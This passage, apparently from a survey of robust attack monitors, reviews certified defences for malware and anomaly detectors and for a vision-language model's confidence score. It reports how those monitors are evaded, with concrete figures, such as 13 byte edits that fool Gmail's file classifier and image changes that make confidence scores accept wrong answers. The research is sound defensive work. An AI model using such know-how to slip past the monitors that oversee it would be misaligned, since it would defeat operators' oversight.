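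Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later ones, with 400 new labels a month. Five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app. None ever evaded a monotone detector. The strongest, a white-box attack, succeeded 96.5% of the time against a version of MalSets without the monotone final layer. The cost shows up in the F1 score on unmodified apps:

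| Design | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |

MalSets loses a fifth of its F1 but still scores slightly higher than the ordinary neural network in the last row. Constraining only that network's final layer lowered its F1 to 17.5, and the white-box attack still evaded it every time.

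Much of MalSets's advantage comes from reading every string, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. If a benign app contains all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector can't catch the malware without raising a false alarm on the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% when the detector reads every string.

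Whether the certificate is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps went into the monthly retraining. The ordinary version of MalSets recovered to an F1 of 36.7, compared with 38.4 for the certified version. The ordinary version's F1 dropped to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps unlikely to be chosen for labelling. The certificate therefore raised F1 by 2 to 8 points under constant attack and lowered it by about 10 when there were no attacks.

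Removing a feature can lower a monotone classifier's score but never raise it, so the robustness proof does not cover an attacker who can rewrite or disguise the malicious code. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with networks trained to be provably robust to both insertions and deletions, using 3,461 malicious PDFs. The monotone classifiers were provably robust on more of the files when the attacker could only insert content, but the networks did better against attacks that were not limited to insertions.

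### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes the majority vote of a detector's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. This gives a robustness certificate for almost any detector, including one too complicated to analyse, because a small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies and so can't change the vote by much.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies raises an alarm. The defender doesn't know the shape of the detector's alarm region, so the proof assumes the worst shape consistent with $p$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that is a region with a flat boundary facing the attacker. After a change $\delta$, the share is then still at least

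$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The defender has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, and therefore uses a cautious lower bound in the formula. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $\sigma = 0.3$ in which the detector labels 90 of 100 copies malicious. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 0.78, so $R \approx 0.3 \times 0.77 \approx 0.23$. If the detector had labeled 900 of 1,000 copies malicious, the radius would be about 0.33, which means extra computation can give the same detector a larger certificate.

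A radius of 0.23 is very small for malware. If a feature is a plain count, adding one item moves the program a distance of 1.

A bigger problem is that the detector Giri and colleagues built doesn't meet the formula's assumptions. It deletes a random 20% of the feature groups and adds Gaussian noise to only 10% of the remaining features, whereas the formula needs noise on all of them. An attacker who changes features that rarely receive noise may be able to shift the vote much faster than the formula allows, so the formula doesn't prove that this detector is robust, though it may well be.

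The tests are also inconclusive. A tool that rewrites programs without changing what they do hardly affected even the unprotected detector, which still caught 99.80% of the malware, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. When the researchers also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random, the unprotected detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. The difference is large, but the smoothed detector had trained on the same sort of noise, and the noise was random rather than chosen by an attacker.

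### Deleting bytes

Adding fractional noise to a program's bytes makes no sense, so Huang and colleagues smooth by deletion. Their method, RS-Del, makes each copy of the file by deleting each byte independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. The certificate covers byte insertions, deletions and replacements, each counted as one edit.

Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original file. So if a share $\mu$ of the original's copies vote "malicious", at least $\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r$ of the altered file's copies do too. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of $r$ edits. If an alarm requires a share $\nu$ of the votes, the certified number of edits is

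$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With 99.5% of bytes deleted and a simple majority vote, a share of 0.9 certifies 101 edits. A unanimous vote certifies 138, and nothing can certify more at that setting. They tested RS-Del with a neural network that reads raw bytes:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unmodified files | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|
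| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

Surprisingly, a detector can work on only one byte in 200. The median certificates are almost at the maximum for each setting, so a better network would hardly help, and only deleting more bytes gives larger certificates. Deletion reduced accuracy much more on a second dataset, where deleting 99% of bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%. Each certificate also takes about a thousand runs of the network.

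A monitor doesn't need a strong guarantee for benign files, so an operator can weaken it to strengthen the guarantee for malicious ones. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for an alarm, which raised the median certificate for malicious files to as many as 582 edits with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, this means raising an alarm when only about 5% of the copies look malicious. A benign file then has a certificate of at most 11 edits, so someone could easily edit it to cause a false alarm, but few attackers would want to.

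The usefulness of a certificate of 100 or so bytes depends on how many bytes an attacker needs to change. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules on a sample of programs and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so changing that many bytes would defeat most of the rules. Attacks on learned detectors can change much more. The median certificate of 137 edits covers about 0.06% of a file, and four of the six published attacks they tried made changes far larger than RS-Del could certify. Smoothing still lowered the success rate of four of the six attacks, though this is a test result rather than a proof.

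### Voting by chunk

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also argues that many attackers use more edits than RS-Del can certify. Its alternative splits the file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and counts the votes. With fixed chunks there is no random sampling, so the certificate is exact.

For example, suppose a monitor splits a one-megabyte program into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes, and 60 vote "malicious". An attacker who overwrites one continuous block can change only the votes of the chunks the block touches. A block of 80,000 bytes touches at most nine chunks, so at least 51 votes for "malicious" remain even if all nine flip. Those 80,000 bytes are hundreds of times as many as RS-Del could certify. But changing one byte in each of ten "malicious" chunks might be enough for a tie.

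Huang and colleagues object that few published attacks on malware detectors change only a single block, and that many of them can easily break a defence that assumes they do. Both sides' criticisms are right. RS-Del covers a few changes anywhere in the file, and chunk voting covers many changes in one place, but neither covers an attacker who scatters many changes throughout the file.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

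A certificate can also come from a limit on how quickly the score changes. A score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for all $x$ and $x'$. An attack that scores above the threshold $\tau$ then stays above it under any change shorter than $(f(x) - \tau)/L$. If an attack scores 0.93, the threshold is 0.6 and $L = 2$, the safe radius is 0.165. This needs only one run of the detector. The difficulty is finding $L$, which has to hold at the steepest point anywhere. For an ordinary deep network, the provable bounds are so high that the radius is useless, and a network designed to have a low $L$ is usually less accurate.

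*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to build a monitor for an image classifier. The monitor raises an alarm on any image that might have been altered to change the classifier's answer, and the system then refuses to answer rather than try to answer correctly despite the alteration.

The monitor looks at the margin $q$, the gap between the classifier's highest class score and the second highest. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the original image's margin and then open up a new one in favour of a wrong class. A change $\delta$ has only limited effect on the scores, so

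$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 - q(x)$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ the altered one. The monitor never sees $x$, but its margin can't be negative. So if the monitor rejects every image with a margin up to $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, it catches every successful attack of size up to $\epsilon$, whatever method produced it.

The certificate therefore guarantees a detection rate of 100% within the radius, and the only drawback is false alarms. Zhang and colleagues measured these on small photographs, using a network with a known $L$. They also tried a local estimate of $L$, which the monitor computes by altering each image and measuring how fast the margin changes. Both versions caught every attack in the test.

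| Largest change $\epsilon$ | False alarms, known $L$ | False alarms, estimated $L$ | Attacks certified, estimated $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 10.1% | 36.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 25.8% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 63.5% | 57.5% |

A change of 0.5 is equivalent to altering one colour of one pixel by half its range, so the false-alarm rates are very high for such small attacks. The rates are still well below those of an older rule, which rejects any image whose certified radius is less than $\epsilon$. This gap is odd because the two rules are the same test under the paper's formulas. It probably comes from differences in how the radii were calculated.

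The local estimate makes the method usable on existing networks but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee is proven only when the estimate is high enough for the particular attack, and checking that requires the original image. Researchers have that image in an experiment, but an operator doesn't, and so can't tell which alarms the proof covers.

The most useful finding is that adversarial training of the classifier reduces the false alarms that come with the certificate. On an ordinary network with the estimated $L$, the more careful of the two detectors had a false-alarm rate of 93.6% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. After adversarial training, the rate fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Adversarial training pushes clean images away from the boundaries between classes, so fewer of them have small margins. However, a false alarm on about one in three clean images is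 still far too high a rate for most purposes.

The results are closer to practical at smaller radii. On a large pretrained network with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the same detector caught every attack with a 3.6% false-alarm rate, and 63% of the attacks met the condition for a proof. The paper's two basic detectors are also much faster than randomised smoothing, taking 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per full-sized photograph, compared with 3.8 seconds for smoothing.

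### Guaranteeing the share of false alarms

Conformal novelty detection certifies something else entirely. It makes no claim about individual events, and instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of alarms in a batch of events and $V$ is the number of false alarms. This differs from the false-alarm rate, which divides $V$ by the number of benign events.

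The method needs $n$ benign events that the detector did not train on, known as the calibration set. It works as follows:

1. Score the calibration set and the new batch.
2. Give each new event $j$ a p-value, $p_j = (1 + \#\{i : s_i > s_j\})/(n+1)$, where the $s_i$ are the calibration scores. An event that looks stranger than almost all the benign ones gets a small p-value.
3. Sort the $m$ p-values in the batch from lowest to highest, and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $\alpha k/m$.
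4. Raise alarms on the first $k$ events.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a batch of five events has p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.055, 0.3 and 0.7. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the first three events raise alarms. On clean data, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$ for any detector and any finite sample, provided that the new benign events are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information. A benign event's score is then equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores.

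The guarantee can cause the method to miss attacks when they are rare. With 1,000 calibration events and a batch of 1,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, but raising a single alarm would require a p-value of 0.0001. The method must therefore raise either at least ten alarms in that batch or none. A single attack among 999 ordinary events would go unreported, however strange it looked.

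Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, asked what happens if an attacker alters benign events to make them look suspicious. Their bound splits the false alarms into two groups. If the batch has $m_0$ benign events and the attacker alters $m_a$ of them, then

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{m_0 - m_a}{m}\,\alpha + m_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

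The first term covers the unaltered benign events, for which the guarantee still holds. The second covers the altered events, assuming that every one becomes a false alarm. With 900 benign events out of 1,000, $\alpha = 0.1$, 50 altered events and about 150 alarms, the bound is $0.085 + 0.333 \approx 0.42$. In a test of this size on artificial data, the measured rate was 0.36.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. When 100 of 1,000 events are real anomalies, the bound keeps the false discovery rate within the 10% target only if the attacker alters no more than one benign event. With 300 anomalies, the limit is nine. The researchers altered 200 benign-looking events in each of four real datasets, including card payments and network connections. This raised the false discovery rate from 1–8% to 45–70%, meaning that about half or more of the alarms were false. An attacker who could see only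 which events raised alarms did nearly as well as one who knew everything. The detectors still caught most of the real anomalies, often more than before the attack.

An attacker who wants to evade the monitor alters real attacks to look benign. This leaves the benign events unchanged, so the limit on false discoveries still holds. But the limit doesn't require the monitor to catch any attacks. If every attack in a batch evades the monitor, it can raise no alarms and still meet its guarantee.

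## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Many of the robust detectors described so far do worse on unmodified events than ordinary detectors. Monotone malware detectors, for example, have to ignore evidence that a program is benign. A defender may be able to reduce this loss if it comes from weak training methods or too little data, but if every robust detector must lose accuracy, the defender can only decide how much to give up.

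The best measurements of the loss come from image classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained classifiers with that of ordinary ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture:

| Images | Largest change allowed | Classifiers compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
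| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points |

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over the years but remains. On CIFAR-10, the ten classifiers most robust under the per-pixel limit averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%.

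### The argument that the two goals conflict

The case for an unavoidable loss rests on four premises:

1. A classifier reaches its highest clean accuracy by combining many features that are each only slightly informative.
2. The allowed changes are large enough to make those features point to the wrong class.
3. The remaining features can't match that accuracy on their own.
4. Real data have this structure, which is why robust classifiers lose accuracy in practice.

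In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed artificial data that satisfy the first three premises and proved that the conflict follows. They suggested that the fourth premise likely explains what happens with real images.

Their example has two classes, which here can be attacks and benign events. One reliable feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for attacks and $-\eta$ for benign events. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each one alone is right only 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out.

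Now let the attacker shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, which is tiny compared with its normal variation. The weak features of an attack then look exactly like those of a benign event, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A cleverer way of combining the features can't avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

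$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

The limit comes from events on which the two kinds of feature disagree. On clean data this happens about 5% of the time, nearly always because the reliable feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of events, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. After manipulation, the features disagree 95% of the time, and the reliable feature is the correct one. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the clean ones, so it still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy on manipulated events to about 19%. More training data wouldn't help, because manipulated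 events of one class match real events of the other.

The same reasoning bounds a monitor's detection rate when only attacks are manipulated. A disguised attack triggers the reliable feature 95% of the time, a benign event triggers it 5% of the time, and the two otherwise look the same. The monitor's detection rate on disguised attacks is therefore at most 19 times its false-alarm rate, whatever rule it uses. A 1% false-alarm limit allows at most 19% detection, and a 0.1% limit allows at most 1.9%. Without disguise, the monitor could catch over 99% of attacks at either limit.

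### Separating the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the classifier's error on clean data. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of events that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. When the events are attacks, the share a monitor misses after manipulation equals the share it already missed plus the share it caught by too small a margin to withstand the manipulation.

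Both parts of the equation could be zero, so it doesn't imply a conflict. The parts conflict when reducing one increases the other. In an example from the same paper, events lie on a line and the correct label changes every $\epsilon$, which is also how far the attacker can move an event. A classifier that matches these labels makes no errors on clean data, but the attacker can move every event into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary to cross, so its error stays at 50% under attack.

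TRADES, the training method that came out of this analysis, gives each part its own term in the loss. Teymourian and colleagues write it in the form that most researchers use:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term penalises mistakes on the original event. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the attacker manipulates the event. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms and is commonly 6 for CIFAR-10.

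Suppose a detector gives an attack a probability of 0.90 and its worst manipulated version a probability of 0.60. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with a weight of 6 the loss is 1.46. A less confident detector that gives both versions 0.75 has a first term of 0.29 and no divergence, so its loss is only 0.29. With a weight below about 0.8, the first detector has the lower loss.

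Raising this weight lowers clean accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) raised it from 1 to 6 on two image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. On a subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points and robust accuracy rose by 2.2. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 4.9.

Sometimes robustness and clean accuracy improve together. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that giving clean examples more weight in training raised a small network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its robust accuracy at the largest attack size from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy from 48.3% to 46.6%. A defender who has tried only one setting therefore can't assume that more robustness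 will lower clean accuracy.

### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues deny that the allowed changes are large enough to make one class look like another in real images. They say that data are $r$-separated if every example is at least $2r$ away from every example of a different class. If so, they prove, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to every change of size up to $r$. For two classes, it's the sign of

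$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{benign}) - \text{dist}(x, \text{attacks})}{2r}$$

where each distance is to the nearest possible member of the class. If an attacker moves an attack by less than $r$, it remains less than $r$ from the attacks and more than $r$ from any benign event, so $f$ stays positive.

They then measured the separation in four sets of images. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attackers in standard tests can change each pixel by only 0.031. The other sets were also separated by more than enough, after they removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. The data in the Tsipras example are not separated, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value.

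The distance between images of different classes suggests that robust and accurate image classifiers can exist, but it doesn't explain how to train one. This distance is the largest difference in any single pixel, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Building the ideal classifier also requires knowing every possible member of each class, and real training falls far short of this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 44% on new ones.

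Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary networks reached 95.9% without dropout and 96.7% with it, so the loss of clean accuracy shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6. The robust figures come from a ten-step gradient attack, and a stronger attack would probably lower them.

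Even when the classes are well separated, learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an ordinary one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that for some separated data, the number of examples needed for a robust linear classifier grows with the number of features, while the number needed for an ordinary one does not. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of robust classification to generalizing to new data, and stresses the role of the amount of training data.

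### When more data closes the gap

Limited data could also cause the loss of clean accuracy seen in practice, even if a perfect classifier exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how training on extra examples can raise clean error even when all their labels are correct.

A version of their example has three features, and the true weights on the first two are 1 and 0. The one original training example involves only the third feature, so a method that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data gives the first two a weight of 0. Adding a correct example in which the first two features are both 1 changes their weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the smallest that fit it. This improves the first weight but worsens the second. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in ordinary data and the second has a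 variance of 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 9 = 2.5$. Enough further examples would determine both weights correctly and remove the error.

Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled data. The defender trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of new inputs, and then runs adversarial training on the original and new examples together. For linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data and manipulations that never change the correct answer, they prove that the clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's. The robust error is then equal to the clean error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

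| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images improved both clean and robust accuracy. They also helped the ordinary model, so a fair comparison requires using them for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model. When both used them, the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

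The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the type of manipulation. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%.

The evidence on how training-set size affects the loss in clean accuracy is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as the data grew. Raghunathan and colleagues describe another group's theoretical result that fits both patterns. In it, small perturbations cause a loss that first grows and then disappears as data increase, while perturbations large enough to change the correct answer cause a permanent loss.

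### What unlimited data can't fix

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (November 2026) quantify this permanent loss precisely for one broad family of data. They assume that an event's probability of being an attack changes smoothly with its features. Unlike separation, this assumption allows ambiguous events, with a probability close to one half.

Suppose this probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of events whose probability is within $t$ of one half is at most proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. An attacker who can move events by a distance $r$ then causes extra error proportional to $r^{0.75}$ in the worst case, which the defender can't avoid even by knowing the distribution exactly. Halving $r$ reduces that error by about 40%.

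They also calculate the best robustness a defender can achieve under a limit on clean error. When the limit is very strict, relaxing it slightly doesn't help. Over a middle range, each increase in the allowed clean error allows a lower robust error, and beyond that range further increases don't help. For some attack sizes, a classifier can't learn at the best possible rate for both kinds of error. In one of their examples, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the extra error under attack by about $n^{1/24}$ for $n$ training examples. With a million examples, that is a factor of only 1.8, ignoring constants.

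These results are strong evidence that more data will not always remove the loss. But they describe the worst distributions in the family, so a particular monitor may do better. They also assume that the attacker can move events of both classes in any direction, whereas a monitor usually needs to withstand only disguised attacks. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which aims to improve clean and robust accuracy together, notes that other researchers have theoretical reasons to doubt that the two inherently conflict. Both views can be right because they make different assumptions about the data.

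### Do monitored data meet these conditions?

A monitor has to separate benign events from everything an attacker can turn an attack into. Modified malware often overlaps with benign software, but much of the overlap comes from information the detector leaves out, so better features can reduce it. In Herzog and colleagues' tests on Android apps, most of the overlap disappeared when the detector used every text string instead of a fixed list.

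In an industrial plant, no separation remains if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, but some may remain if the attacker controls only a few.

The self-training proof assumes that a manipulation never changes the correct label. Edits that keep malware working meet this condition, but a change that reopens a plant's closed valves doesn't, because it ends the attack. Operators usually have plenty of unlabelled events, which should help, but the ordinary model has to label them. If it mislabels an evasive attack as benign, robust training will train the new detector to miss similar attacks too.

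Labels are also scarce for new malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* hardens a detector that learns from many labelled older programs and a few labelled newer ones. It replaces malware in the training data with edited versions that still work, and compares the results at three false-alarm rates. Replacing only the newer malware reduced the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%, and the detection rate on unmodified malware stayed similar. Replacing the older malware as well reduced the attack's success rate to 3.2%, but lowered detection of unmodified malware by 32–44%.

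The best choice was different for gradient attacks on the feature vectors. Manipulating only the newer examples left the attacks with a success rate of 28.6%, while manipulating both sets lowered it to as little as 3.2%. Training against one kind of attack gave no protection against the other, so a defender facing both can't assume the smaller loss of clean accuracy.

### Gmail's file-type classifier

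Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and choose a suitable malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, malware may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases.

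Nasr and colleagues first tried adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 99% without it, 97% when training allowed for changes of 10 bytes, and below 90% when it allowed for 15. Errors on ordinary files therefore tripled at 10 bytes and rose more than tenfold at 15. Training against larger changes did make the classifier more robust, but attackers can change more bytes than the training allowed for, and those who did succeeded nearly every time. The researchers dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users, and because attackers could use the same training to build better substitute models.

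Another defense was to keep the real model private, for example by retraining it or changing which bytes it reads. This preserved clean accuracy, but an attacker who trained enough substitute models could overcome it.

The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. Full encryption would hide the patterns the classifier needs, and accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. One round left accuracy largely intact and added less than a microsecond per file. An attacker can still train substitute models, but without the key, changes that mislead the substitutes seldom mislead the real classifier. In the test, an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

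This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that the attacker knows the classifier. The key makes successful changes harder to find but doesn't remove them. An attacker who obtained the key or could send enough test files could still succeed, and even random changes to many bytes sometimes cause errors. Using a key was probably the better choice for Gmail, because the public release of Magika had given attackers an exact copy of the production model. It would be a poor substitute for robustness in a monitor whose attackers may read its settings.

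### Confidence scores that can't be both informative and robust

A system that uses a vision-language model to answer questions about images may accept an answer only if a confidence score is high enough, so the score acts as a monitor for wrong answers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make small changes to the image to alter this score without changing the answer's text. One such monitor accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

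The researchers then tried to train a better score. They adversarially trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, with four weights on robustness. They did this for four models on three sets of questions, then attacked each trained probe again. They decided before starting that success required an AUC on clean images higher than the answer's text alone would allow and an AUC under attack above 0.55.

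No probe met the criterion. For the model Gemma on a set of yes-or-no questions, the lightest weight gave an AUC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The weight that worked best under attack raised the AUC there to 0.385, still worse than guessing, and lowered the clean AUC to 0.629. The probe that came closest, on the model LLaVA, reached 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack.

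Overlap again helps explain the failure. The researchers paired correct and wrong answers that had the same text, then compared the ranges over which an attacker could move each answer's confidence score. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the ranges overlapped for at least 79% of the pairs, so the attacker could make the wrong answer's score match or exceed the correct one's. These ranges come from probes and other scores before adversarial training. They overlap because the scores are so easy to move, not necessarily because the images are alike.

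The result doesn't prove that a robust confidence score is impossible, because the probes could only read the model's existing activations, and nobody retrained the model to produce activations that are harder to manipulate. The attacker in these tests also had full access and knew which answers were correct. On long answers, probes on two of the four models kept an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why the other two models' results differed.

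### When the loss is inherent

The loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable when an attacker can make an attack match real benign events on everything the monitor measures. If disguised attacks can copy the features of 2% of benign events, a monitor that catches every such disguise must also flag those events, so its false-alarm rate is at least 2%. No training method can then provide full protection under a 1% false-alarm limit. The operator can measure something the attacker can't copy, limit what the attacker can control, or accept that some disguises will succeed.

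The loss of clean accuracy can be reduced when disguised attacks can still be distinguished from harmless inputs but the detector hasn't learned how. More labelled or unlabelled data, dropout, or retraining the layers that produce the features may then help. Defenders can also stop training against changes that no attacker could make.

An operator can check for both causes before giving up clean accuracy for robustness. To estimate the overlap, the operator can compare disguised attacks with a large sample of benign events. To test whether more data would help, the operator can train ordinary and robust detectors on a quarter, half and all of the data, set their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, and see whether the loss in detection is still shrinking at the full dataset. If it is, collecting more data is probably better than weakening the robustness target. If the loss has levelled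 off and the overlap is large, the monitor needs better features.

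## What false alarms cost in deployed monitors

Several of the tests described so far set the false-alarm rate at 1%. On a busy network that can be far too high, because benign events vastly outnumber attacks. Take a monitor that scores a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and detects 90% of the attacks:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Attacks detected a day | Share of alarms that are real |
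|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 90 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, more than half of the alarms are false. Catching more attacks hardly helps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### The base-rate problem

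Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out this problem for computer security. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and people tend to forget it when they judge how much an alarm means. Bayes' theorem puts it back in. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm,

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

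Here $P(A \mid I)$ is the detection rate and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, $P(I)$ is tiny and $P(\neg I)$ is almost 1, so the false-alarm rate largely determines the result.

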